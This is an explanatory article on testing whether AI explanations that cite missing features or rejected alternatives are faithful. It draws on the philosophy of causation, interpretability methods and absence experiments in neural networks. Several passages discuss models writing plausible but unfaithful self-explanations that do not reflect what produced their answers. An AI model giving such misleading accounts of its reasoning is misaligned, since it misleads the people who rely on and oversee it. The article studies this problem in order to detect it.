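# Checking whether explanations that cite missing features or rejected alternatives are faithful

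## What are contrastive and negative reasons, and what would it mean to check them?

An explanation of an AI model's output usually names something in the input that led to it, such as the snout that led an image classifier to label a photograph "dog". Some explanations instead give an *absence reason*, which has the form "because X was absent" and says that a missing feature helped cause the decision. Others give a *contrastive reason*, which has the form "A rather than B" and says why one outcome occurred instead of a particular alternative. People often use both kinds of reason, and so do language models, which learn from what people have written. Checking whether these reasons are true of the model is harder than checking ordinary reasons, and the usual tests need changing before they apply.

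### One sentence, two claims

Suppose a language model reads a clinical note about a patient who has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no chills and no sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs). The model answers "flu" and explains, "flu rather than pneumonia, because there are no chills and no sputum". This example is adapted from *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), where cough, cold and fever fit both illnesses and the absence of sputum and chills settles the diagnosis. The paper uses the medical term *pertinent negative* for a feature whose absence is necessary for the decision.

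The word "because" introduces an absence reason. If that reason is true, a note that recorded chills would have made the model less likely to answer flu. The words "rather than pneumonia" also make the reason contrastive. Flu is the *fact*, the outcome that occurred, and pneumonia is the *foil*, the alternative that did not. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) adopts these terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton for AI research. If the contrast holds, the missing symptoms favour flu over pneumonia in particular.

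An explanation can give a negative reason without a contrastive one, or the reverse. "Flu, because there is no sputum" names no rejected alternative, and "flu rather than pneumonia, because it came on overnight" cites nothing absent. One claim can also be true while the other is false. For example, the absence of chills might make the model more likely to answer flu and, by the same amount, more likely to answer pneumonia. The absence would then affect the answer without explaining why the model chose flu over pneumonia.

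The sentence about flu is a *self-explanation*, meaning that the model wrote it by the same word-by-word process that produced the diagnosis. Other explanations come from a procedure outside the model. Dhurandhar and colleagues' method, for example, searches for the smallest addition to an input that would change a classifier's answer. An outside method brings in assumptions, such as what an absent feature looks like in a photograph, but it computes its result from the model's behaviour. Nothing guarantees a similar link for a self-explanation. Medical textbooks often rule out an illness by a missing symptom, and a model trained on enough of them can write a sentence that does the same, whether or not the absence of chills affected its answer.

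### Stated and unmentioned absences

Chills can be absent from a doctor's note in two ways. The doctor may have written "no chills" (a *stated absence*), which suggests that somebody asked, or the note may not mention chills (an *unmentioned absence*), possibly because nobody asked. If nobody asked, a model that explains its answer by saying "there are no chills" presents missing information as a finding about the patient.

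People who label medical records regularly have to distinguish a finding that a report rules out from one it doesn't mention. For a large collection of chest X-rays, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, had two radiologists read 1,000 written reports and mark each of 14 observations as confidently present, confidently absent, uncertainly present or not mentioned. In one sample report, both conditions in the phrase "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" are labelled zero, while lung lesions, which the report doesn't mention, are left blank. The counts for the training set omit this distinction. Their only columns are positive, uncertain and negative, and the three add up to 100 per cent, so a report that rules out pneumonia is counted in the same column as one that never mentions it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, began with another set of X-ray reports whose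 labels did separate "negative" from "unmentioned". Working with a radiologist, they found the line between the two vague and switched to a five-step scale from confidently present to confidently absent, with "neutral" in the middle.

To test what a model would do with a patient who has chills, the tester has to edit the two sorts of note differently. If the note says "no chills", the tester must replace that with "chills", because deleting the phrase only leaves chills unmentioned. If the note doesn't mention chills, the tester must add them to the note.

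### Faithful and plausible

If a doctor reads the model's explanation and accepts it, that shows the explanation is *plausible*, meaning convincing to people. It may still not be *faithful*, meaning accurate about what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no cause to doubt it.

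They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. A person who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude correct answers supplied by people, because these measure what the model ought to have done. In the flu example, a specialist might well object to the model's reason, since real flu often brings chills. But if the missing chills did make the model more likely to predict flu, the explanation is faithful, and the specialist has found a fault in the model.

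Showing that people work better with explanations than without them does not establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

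Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for measures of how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. For the flu sentence, this means measuring how much the missing chills and the missing sputum each contributed, and checking whether they would do the same in similar notes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, makes the same distinction between explanations that look reasonable and explanations that reflect the computation.

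### Why negative reasons are harder to check

If the model's explanation had been "flu, because of the fever", a tester could easily run a first check by deleting the fever from the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers call this *erasure*. It suits heat-map explanations, which colour each word of the input by its supposed importance, because the tester can erase a coloured word to check whether it mattered.

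Attribution methods score each part of an input by its contribution to the output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that these methods highlight only what the input contains, so they cannot directly show that a missing feature contributed. If the note says "no chills", a heat-map can colour those two words, but the colour does not show whether the model took them as a denial or merely reacted to the word "chills". If the note does not mention chills, there are no words to colour or erase, so the heat-map cannot show that the omission was a reason for the output.

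The model itself may also have difficulty detecting what is missing. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to gather information from different parts of a text. At each word, the network computes a query, compares it with the keys of the available words, and takes the most information from the words whose keys match best. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find lines deleted from a document, and suggests that omissions are hard for attention because a gap has no key to match. This hypothesis covers only one part of the network, so a model might still register an absence in some other way.

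A model can make a prediction solely because certain features are missing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, consider classifiers that first select some words from a text and then predict from those words only. Such a classifier might treat one class as the default and choose it whenever signs of all the other classes are missing. If flu were the default among several illnesses, the classifier would still select some words from a patient's note, perhaps "cough" and "fever". A reader would take those words for the reason, but the classifier would have chosen flu because nothing in the note suggested another illness.

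The natural remedy is an *insertion test*, which reverses erasure by adding the feature said to be missing. There are many ways to add chills to a note ("chills", "mild chills last night", "shaking chills for three days"), but only one way to delete the word "fever" from it. The answer might also change just because the note is longer or the patient sounds more ill. A fair test therefore needs a *matched control*, an edit that is the same in every relevant respect but leaves out the feature being tested. For example, the control could add a symptom that doesn't help distinguish flu from pneumonia.

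Many other things are also missing from the note, such as a rash, a stiff neck, a snakebite or a chest X-ray showing pneumonia. Adding the X-ray finding would probably change the answer, so by a simple what-if test its absence is also a reason for "flu", and perhaps a stronger one than the absence of chills. Yet nobody would think to cite it. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept that an explanation cannot list every absence, and look for a minimal set that separates the input from the closest other class. This leaves open what counts as closest, and more than one minimal set may exist. So a test can confirm that an absence made a difference without showing that it was the right one to mention.

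People often leave the foil unstated, which may also make an explanation hard to check. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", which may ask why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either action. People are good at guessing the intended foil from wording and tone. An AI system may have to infer it, and so may a tester who has only the explanation "flu, because there is no sputum". The missing sputum could distinguish flu from pneumonia but not from a common cold. Until the tester knows which alternative is meant, they can't tell which change in the output would count against the explanation.

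### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Editing the note tests the model only from the outside. Researchers with access to the network's internal numbers can also look inside. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a tool that brings such methods to non-experts, divides them into techniques that read the internal state and techniques that alter it. Reading the state can show what the model represents, but researchers have to alter it to find out which of those representations the model uses.

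The state in question is a set of *hidden states*. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector, or list of numbers, that the network computes at a given layer and token position. In most language models, a hidden state can depend on earlier positions but not on later ones. So in the phrase "no chills", the hidden state at "chills" can carry the information that "no" came before it, but the hidden state at "no" cannot carry information about the "chills" that follows.

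After the last layer, the network turns the hidden state into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the logit of the fact minus the logit of the foil, here flu minus pneumonia. If the logits are 6 and 4, the difference is 2, and flu is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as pneumonia. If adding chills to the note reduces the difference to 0.5, flu is still more probable, but by much less, and a tester who looked only at the final answer would miss the change. The measure suits contrastive reasons because a symptom that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also uses it to compare two names that could complete a sentence. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends it over probability, which exaggerates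 effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from hidden states. They could collect notes that record chills, notes that record their absence and notes that omit them, and train a probe to tell the three apart. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain the distinction. Barez and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model uses the distinction, because later layers may not use the information and a powerful enough probe may infer the property from other clues.

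The *logit lens*, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives the formula as p = softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is the hidden state, LN is the network's last rescaling step, W is the matrix that produces the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. On the clinical note, the lens might show "pneumonia" ranking high in the middle layers before "flu" overtakes it. Lincroft and colleagues explain why such evidence is only suggestive. Later layers can overwrite what the lens picks up, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked word.

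*Activation patching* alters the model's hidden state instead. Suppose two notes differ only in that one says "no chills" and the other "has chills", and the model answers flu to the first and pneumonia to the second. The researcher runs the second note again, replacing one hidden state with its counterpart from the first. If the answer changes to flu, that state was sufficient to restore it. Copying the state from the note with chills into the note without tests whether the original state was necessary to keep the flu answer. The two results can differ, for example when the network holds the same information in two places, so that either copy may be sufficient and neither necessary. Unmentioned absences are also hard to test this way, because a note that doesn't mention chills has no position for the word, and the researcher must patch at a later point where the two notes line up again.

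Finally, a *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that splits a hidden state into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For the clinical note, the active features might include ones for fever, coughing and respiratory illness. If the missing chills appear only as a "chills" feature at zero, they are easy to overlook because nearly every other feature in the dictionary is at zero too.

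## When is "because X was absent" or "rather than Y" true?

A tester who wants to check "flu rather than pneumonia, because there are no chills" first has to know what would make the sentence true. Philosophers have argued for decades about explanations that contrast two outcomes and explanations that cite an absence, and some of their disagreements affect how to design the test.

### What "rather than" asks for

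In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen held that a why-question comes with a *contrast class*, the set of possible outcomes the questioner has in mind, only one of which occurred. Each reading of Miller's question about why Elizabeth opened the door has a different contrast class. Van Fraassen relied largely on context to settle which facts are relevant, so he explained what a contrastive question is more fully than what a correct answer must contain.

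Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, rejects answering in two steps, by explaining the fact and then pointing out that it ruled out the foil. Suppose Smith contracts paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones fell ill, even though Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. The two-step method also fails when the fact does rule out the foil. Only one runner can win a race, so by this method any explanation of Johnson's victory would also explain why he won rather than each of his rivals. But high altitude might explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, and not why he won rather than Williams, if Williams also runs well at altitude.

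The philosopher David Lewis proposed explaining "P rather than Q" by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. In his example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton points out that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain the choice. Similarly, when a model says "flu rather than pneumonia, because the note fits flu", its reason doesn't explain the choice if the note fits pneumonia equally well.

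Lipton's own *difference condition*, from 1990, requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil not happening. The Monash invitation therefore explains the choice of Monash over Oxford only if Oxford sent none. Lipton took the idea from the controlled experiment, in which two cases differ in one possible cause and in the outcome. He admits that he has not defined "counterpart", and that the condition works less smoothly when there is only one actual case, such as a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell.

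Lipton says the ideal comparison would be between Smith as he is and Smith as he would have been without paresis. Nobody can observe the second Smith, so Jones has to stand in for him. With an AI model, the tester can get much closer to the ideal by running the same network on the original note and on an edited one. Starting from the input also helps, because Lipton points out that reasoning back from a changed outcome is much vaguer. If a match had not lit, for example, it is hard to know whether anyone would still have struck it. Similarly, many different notes could have led the model to answer pneumonia, but the tester can measure the effect of adding a particular phrase to this note.

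Lipton's version of the condition accepts only causes that are present in the history of the fact. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, extend it to events that are absent from that history but present in the foil's. If Roger gets scurvy at sea and his twin Giles does not, the explanation may be that only Giles ate fresh fruit. They also observe that any contrast can be reversed. If chills explain why one patient's note led to "pneumonia rather than flu", then the absence of chills should explain why an otherwise identical note led to "flu rather than pneumonia". If a model gives the first explanation for one patient but denies the second for the other, its explanations contradict each other.

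Jonathan Schaffer treats causation itself as contrastive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* presents his view after two other proposals, one inspired by van Fraassen that adds an alternative to the effect and another that adds one to the cause. Schaffer adds both. By the definition that Weber and De Bal quote from his *Contrastive Causation* (2005), a causal relation has four places, which hold a cause, one or more alternatives to it, an effect, and one or more alternatives to that. On this view, the model's explanation is incomplete unless it includes an alternative to the missing chills as well as to flu. A note that says "no chills" could be compared with one that says "mild chills", one that says "shaking chills for three days", or one that doesn't mention chills, and each comparison could give a different result.

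### Can something missing be a cause?

Lewis thought that causation was fundamentally a matter of what would have happened otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he wanted his theory to allow for cases such as a gardener whose failure to water the plants causes their death. Beebee, in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004), denies that such cases exist. She takes causation to be a relation between events, and a failure to water the plants isn't an event, so it cannot cause anything.

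Yet Beebee accepts that the plants died *because* nobody watered them. On her view, an explanation can be true by giving information about an event's causal history, even if it names no cause. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is true even though there is no event of somebody or other shooting him in addition to the particular shot. In the same way, "the orchids died because Flora failed to water them" conveys that their history contained no watering by Flora, and that they would have lived if it had. Lewis thought it absurd to deny that absences are causes, because this implies that the void of space is not deadly. Beebee replies that a person thrown into the void dies of events in the body, such as boiling blood, and that the void explains the death because nothing was there to prevent those events.

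Schaffer places the causal connection in the alternative course of events, where watering the plant would have led to its survival. *The Absent Relata Problem* rejects this as "causality by the other path" and defends absences as real causes, provided that talk of them refers loosely to some actual state of affairs. The choice of state matters. *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* objects to saying that a gardener's nap killed the plant, because the plant would also have died if he had watched the news or worked on his novel instead. Similarly, chills can be missing from a note in several ways ("no chills", "denies chills", or no mention of them), and a reason that cites their absence in general implies that the model would treat these alike.

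The dispute matters less to a tester under James Woodward's approach to causation. He asks whether the outcome would change under an *intervention*, a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable. "Chills" is then a variable that can be set to present or absent. Tests need matched controls because the change must not affect the outcome by any other route. Lewis and Beebee disagree about whether to call the absence a cause, but both would expect the orchids to live if Flora watered them, and they would expect the same result as each other from an experiment on a model.

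### The gardener, the Queen and too many absences

A plant that died would have lived if the gardener had watered it, but also if the Queen had, so her failure to water it seems to explain its death just as well as his. Lavelle and colleagues call this the *many absences problem*. In their example, the milk goes off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge, but neither did the Queen or any trained rhesus monkeys.

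Lewis replies that all these absences are causes, but that most are not worth mentioning. He observes that an absence of nerve gas is keeping us alive at this moment. His view needs no special rule for absences, but Baltimore (2011) notes that common sense would count everybody else's failure to water the plant as a background condition, not a cause. Beebee's view allows a great many true explanations instead of a great many causes. On her view, "the orchids died because you failed to water them" is true even if you live on the other side of the world, though it would seldom be an adequate answer. Lavelle and colleagues think it is simpler to exclude irrelevant absences from the start than to admit them all and remove them afterwards.

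A second reply, suggested by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is that people single out an omission as a cause when it is abnormal. If Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids and the other neighbours never do, people blame Flora when the orchids go unwatered. Beebee, following the legal theorist Jane Stapleton, finds this too narrow, because most people would say that an owner who ignored his dog's eye disease caused its blindness, even if he had always neglected the animal. They single him out because he had a duty to care for the dog. Sarah McGrath has defended an account of causation by omission that appeals to what is normal, in a sense that can include standards such as duties.

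Beebee objects that whether an omission caused a death would then depend on human standards, which vary, and that even regular behaviour can be ambiguous. If Flora does favours for her neighbours but always gives up after a month, it is unclear whether her stopping after thirty days is normal. Schaffer and Thomas Blanchard have also criticised a related proposal, which adds a distinction between default and deviant values to causal models. AI explanations raise a further difficulty, because medical norms may tell us which missing symptoms a doctor would want to hear about, but a network may respond to something no doctor would consider, such as a missing letterhead. A test that accepted only normal-sounding absences as true reasons would reward plausibility instead of faithfulness.

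Beebee constructs a third reply for her opponents, in which an absence counts as a cause only if the missing event happens in a possible world reasonably close to ours. This would exclude the Queen's failure to water the plant, since she was never likely to water it. But Beebee finds no principled way to decide how close that world must be, and no reason to expect the same limit to suit every case. Testers make a similar choice whenever they decide which edits to a note are realistic.

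Lavelle and colleagues rely on the contrast instead. When Daisy's houseplant dies, people compare its death with the plant surviving in her house under her usual care. The Queen has no part in that alternative, so her failure does not explain the difference. The nerve gas example is also easier to handle, because "Why are we staying alive?" has no definite foil in most settings. If others nearby were dying of gas, its absence here could be the right explanation. So could the absence of a meteor impact, if a large meteor had just missed us.

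That is only a partial solution, however, because the foil "alive under Daisy's care" already includes the person to be blamed.

If the foil is simply "alive", watering by the Queen would also have brought it about. Similarly, naming pneumonia as the foil in the clinical note only narrows the list of candidate reasons. It rules out the missing rash and the missing snakebite, but not the missing X-ray finding.

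Their most useful proposal for a tester is *difference closure*, which means making the history of the fact like that of the foil and seeing whether the foil results. Daisy's housekeeper admits that he did not water the plant, but says it had botrytis, a fungal disease, and would have died even if he had. Similarly, if chills are added to the note and the model favours flu as strongly as before, the absence of chills appears to have made no difference.

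### Miller's definitions

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2021) turns Lipton's condition into a formal definition. It uses Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's structural models, which consist of variables and functions that compute some variables from others. One can change a variable and recompute the rest to see what would have happened. In these models, a set of values X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome if both occurred, changing X would have prevented the outcome (perhaps while holding other variables at their actual values), and no smaller set meets these conditions. Any part of an actual cause is a *partial cause*.

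For alternatives to a single event, a contrastive cause is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, that meets five conditions:

1. X = x is a partial cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = y is a partial cause of the foil.
4. The two halves of the pair have no value in common. This is Lipton's difference condition.
5. X is as large as it can be while meeting the other four.

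Miller illustrates this with a program that classifies arthropods. A bee has six legs, five eyes, a stinger and four wings, while a fly has six legs, five eyes, no stinger and two wings. Having six legs is a cause of the answer "bee", but the stinger and four wings are what explain "bee rather than fly". Changing only the wings would produce "unknown", because the program has no entry for a two-winged insect with a stinger. Miller proves that making a full, consistent set of the contrastive changes together produces the foil. Failing to reach the foil by changing one feature therefore doesn't refute the reason.

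People also compare two events that both happened, as in "Why flu for this patient but pneumonia for the last one?" Miller calls these *bi-factual* questions and the second outcome a *surrogate* instead of a foil. The definition is simpler here because it involves no imagined situation. X = x must be a partial cause of the first outcome in the first case, and X = y must be a partial cause of the second outcome in the second case. The two halves of the explanation must again have no value in common, and X must be as large as possible. A more general version lets the explanation cite a change in the model, for example after retraining. Miller mentions intensive-care clinicians who wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms and different diagnoses, and he knew of no work in explainable AI that answered this kind of question.

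He also proves a result that supports using the logit difference. If only the fact or the foil could have occurred, the ordinary causes of the fact are exactly its contrastive causes. For a language model, the probability of flu given that the answer is either flu or pneumonia is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the flu logit minus the pneumonia logit. A difference of 2 gives 88 per cent and a difference of 0.5 gives 62 per cent, whatever the scores of the other answers.

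### A model with two symptoms

A very small model makes the distinction easier to see. It looks only at fever and chills, and follows these rules:

| Fever | Chills | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | flu |
| yes | yes | pneumonia |
| no | no | neither |
| no | yes | neither |

The patient has a fever and no chills, so the model answers "flu". Without the fever it would have answered "neither", and with chills it would have answered "pneumonia", so the fever and the absence of chills are both causes of "flu". But pneumonia also requires a fever. Since fever has the same value on both sides of the contrast between flu and pneumonia, it fails Miller's fourth condition, and the only contrastive cause is ⟨no chills, chills⟩. It is therefore true that the model answered "flu" because of the fever, but false that it answered "flu" rather than "pneumonia" because of the fever.

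Numerical scores can show the same thing in degrees. Suppose flu scores 4 with a fever and 0 without, pneumonia scores 1 less than flu without chills and 2 more than flu with them, and "neither" scores 3. These scores reproduce the table. For the patient's note, flu has a probability of 58 per cent and scores 1 more than pneumonia. Removing the fever cuts the probability of flu to 5 per cent, but flu still scores 1 more than pneumonia. Adding chills to the original note cuts the probability of flu to 11 per cent and makes flu score 2 less than pneumonia. A tester who measured only the probability of flu would conclude that both symptoms mattered, and would miss that only chills affect the choice between flu and pneumonia.

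The full explanation cites two absences, chills and sputum, and the effect of adding just one of them depends on the exact rule. Suppose that, given a fever, either symptom is enough for pneumonia. Then adding either one alone changes the answer. If pneumonia instead requires both, adding only one leaves the answer at flu, and a tester who tried them separately would wrongly conclude that neither absence mattered. Miller's definition avoids this error because, under it, the two absences together form an actual cause and each is a partial cause. He gives a similar case, in which a program checks the labels on images and passes any image that lacks either a human label or a classification of its own, so if both are missing, supplying only one makes no difference.

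### Five claims to test

"Flu rather than pneumonia, because there are no chills" therefore makes several claims, each of which can be false while others are true.

1. *X was absent.* The note must lack chills, and if the model presents this as a finding about the patient, the note must actually deny them.
2. *Adding X would have weakened the decision.* With chills in the note, flu would have been less probable. Where several absences work together, the tester has to add them together as well.
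3. *X bears on the margin between fact and foil.* Adding chills must reduce flu's lead over pneumonia. A rash might make measles more probable and flu less so, yet leave that lead unchanged.
4. *The foil was a live option.* Pneumonia must have been an answer that the model could have given, and a serious competitor on this note.
5. *The model's internal computation used the absence.* The missing chills must have affected the answer through the network's own processing, and not merely appear in a sentence written afterwards.

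Lewis's view of causation and Beebee's view of "because" both require the first two claims. Lewis and Beebee usually state the second claim in all-or-nothing terms, and Beebee says that she ignores cases of mere chance for simplicity. Someone testing a language model, however, will mostly be measuring changes in probability. Woodward requires the same two claims, provided that the edit has no side effects. McGrath adds a condition about what is normal, which is not on the list because it concerns the standards people use to judge an omission, not what the model did.

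The third claim comes from the theories of contrast. Lipton's condition, as extended to absences by Lavelle and colleagues, requires it, and so do Schaffer's four-place relation and Miller's definition. These accounts differ over the fourth claim. Miller requires only that some possible input would produce the foil, and if none would, he thinks the right reply is to say so. Lavelle and colleagues want an alternative that branches off close to what happened, as with the meteor that just missed. Schaffer lets context help determine which alternatives matter. Miller's requirement is too weak for a language model because, for almost any answer, some input would produce it. A tester therefore also needs to know how strongly the model favoured pneumonia on the note it read.

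None of these theories explicitly requires the fifth claim. It comes from the demand for faithfulness, and it has a weaker and a stronger reading. Suppose the model answers flu by default and switches to pneumonia only when the input contains the word "chills". Adding "chills" would change the answer, so its absence made a difference, which is enough for the weaker reading. The stronger reading requires that something inside the network detected the absence, and nothing in this model did.

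## How can a neural network register that something is missing?

A network can detect that a feature is missing without any special mechanism. It can give a unit (a neuron, or any other single number it computes) a positive starting value and lower that value when the feature appears. The unit then stays high whenever the feature is missing.

Hesse and colleagues call this an *encoded absence*. They compare a unit's activation on two versions of an input, one with a concept such as a dog's snout (C = 1) and one without it (C = 0). The unit encodes the concept's absence in that input if

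f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0).

A concept here is a set of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way, and people add labels like "snout" afterwards.

A unit can register that a concept is missing if it has a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept and a source of positive drive that keeps it active when the concept is missing. The drive can come from another concept, from an average over the previous layer or from a constant. For example, a flu unit with a constant of 1 and a weight of −3 from a chills detector has the value 1 without chills and −2 with them. If fever supplied the drive, the unit would respond to fever without chills. Hesse and colleagues point to a similar circuit in the fruit fly, where a neuron responds to rightward motion only if there is no leftward motion. This lets the fly distinguish something moving right from an approaching predator,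 which produces motion in several directions.

The definition is broad, especially once Hesse and colleagues extend it from single units to directions, which are weighted combinations of units. For example, the model that answers flu by default and switches to pneumonia when it reads "chills" might have a flu score that is always 1 and a pneumonia score that rises from 0 to 3 when chills appear. Neither score is higher when chills are missing. But flu minus pneumonia is a direction, and it falls from 1 to −2 when chills appear, so by the extended definition it encodes the absence of chills. In the same way, the fact's score minus the foil's encodes any absence that increases the difference between them. To show that something inside the network detected the absence, a tester has to find a unit or direction in an earlier layer that becomes more active when chills are missing, and show that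 later layers use it.

### From one green pixel to ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues trained a two-layer network to distinguish images with a green pixel from images without one. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a unit that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from a unit that responds to green, as in the construction above. When the researchers added a green pixel to images without one, this output fell on average from 0.22 to −0.11. The other output learned to encode the absence of red pixels, even though red pixels carried no information about the class.

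They looked for encoded absences in realistic networks by using models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they found the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the unit's activation again. Some patches were random, and others were the ones that activated the unit most or least. The table gives mean activations for two of the networks.

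| Patch inserted | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patch is the matched control because it covers the same area and has similarly unnatural edges. In VGG19, the random patch lowers activation by 0.30 and the least activating patch lowers it by 2.04, which leaves a drop of 1.74 attributable to what the patch depicts. In ResNet-50, the effect was strong in the first and last layer blocks and weaker in between. Least activating patches lowered activation significantly more than random ones in all 512 of VGG19's final units, in 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and in 615 of 768 in an image transformer.

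These counts are less surprising than they look, because the researchers had selected each unit's patches for activating it weakly. But the experiment also shows that a pattern that gives a low activation on its own suppresses the unit when placed next to things the unit responds to.

Suppressing a unit may not change the network's answer, so Hesse and colleagues tested this on images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They found the most important unit for each image and pasted that unit's eight least activating patches around the border. The answer changed for 84 per cent of images, compared with 8 per cent when the patches were random. But a patch that shows a squirrel monkey can suppress a dog unit and also be evidence for "squirrel monkey". When the researchers stopped every unit from rising above its original level, so that the patches could only suppress, the answer changed for 8.2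 per cent of images with the least activating patches and 3.5 per cent with random ones. Suppression alone changed some answers, but most of the 84 per cent depended on new evidence for another class.

They also looked at which concepts suppressed which units. For instance, a unit that was important for recognising Border Collies responded less to patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed. They suggest that networks use absences to separate similar classes, as a doctor rules out a similar illness. Their evidence is qualitative. They show three units, each with three patches chosen by hand from a set of eight. They printed the full sets for two of these units, and these included several unrelated concepts.

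Some earlier methods attach the word "not" to units. Mu and Andreas (2020) mark the regions of each image where a unit is active, then search for the logical formula that best matches those regions, such as "dog AND NOT grass". Here NOT means only that the unit's active regions do not overlap with grass, which would also be true of a unit that ignores grass. Hesse and colleagues inserted patches of the concepts that this method had marked with NOT. The units' mean activation in VGG19 was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random patches, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with both. If such a method labelled a unit "NOT chills", a tester could not conclude that adding chills would suppress it.

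### Why importance scores leave absences out

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, begin their account of attribution with a linear model, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Each input contributes its weight times its value, and the contributions add up to the output. Suppose a linear model computes flu's lead over pneumonia as

d = (overnight onset) − 3 × (chills) − 2 × (sputum),

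where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. For a patient whose illness came on overnight, with no chills or sputum, d is 1. Weight times value gives the onset a contribution of 1. Chills get −3 × 0 = 0 and sputum gets −2 × 0 = 0, so neither missing symptom appears to matter. Yet adding chills would change d from 1 to −2.

The usual remedy is to compare the input with a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for "nothing in particular". Each feature's contribution is then its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. The table shows the contributions for the same patient with three baselines. The last baseline assumes that half of all patients fall ill overnight, 20 per cent have chills and 60 per cent have sputum.

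| Baseline | Onset | Chills | Sputum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All features present | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average patient | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

In every row the total equals the patient's score minus the baseline's score, so the totals are no reason to prefer one row. With the first baseline, neither absence shows up in the explanation. With the second, the missing chills are the main reason. With the third, the main reason is the missing sputum, because sputum is common among these patients and its absence is therefore more unusual. Choosing a baseline means choosing what to contrast the missing chills with, a choice that Schaffer's account of causation also requires.

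The zero for chills also depends on how the data represents the symptom. Suppose the designer replaces "chills" with "no chills", a feature that is 1 when the symptom is missing. The term −3 × (chills) becomes 3 × (no chills) − 3, and the model's outputs stay the same. But weight times value now gives the missing chills a contribution of 3. Hesse and colleagues note that tables of data may record absences explicitly like this. Photographs don't record absences explicitly, and they have no neutral value for "no snout" because something else has to fill that part of the picture.

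Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, extends the use of a baseline to networks that are not linear. It averages the output's sensitivity to each input value along a straight path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the input value minus its baseline value. Hesse and colleagues used a baseline of zeros, a black image, so any black pixel scores zero. For the "no green pixel" output, the method highlighted only the red and blue pixels that supply the positive drive. They also tried a method that swaps patches between two images until the answer changes. It picked out the green pixel but could not show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both.

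The same difficulty affects research on self-explanations. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared explanations written by the language model DeepSeek-R1 with evidence that a separate linear classifier found in the same texts. Explanations of correct answers mentioned more of the words that supported the answer, and explanations of wrong answers mentioned more of the words that counted against it. Patil scored each word by multiplying its weight in the classifier by its TF-IDF value, which measures how characteristic the word is of the text, and used only words with a nonzero TF-IDF value. A film review may seem favourable partly because it never uses the word "boring", but this measure cannot count the missing word as evidence, so an explanation that cited it would get no credit for doing so.

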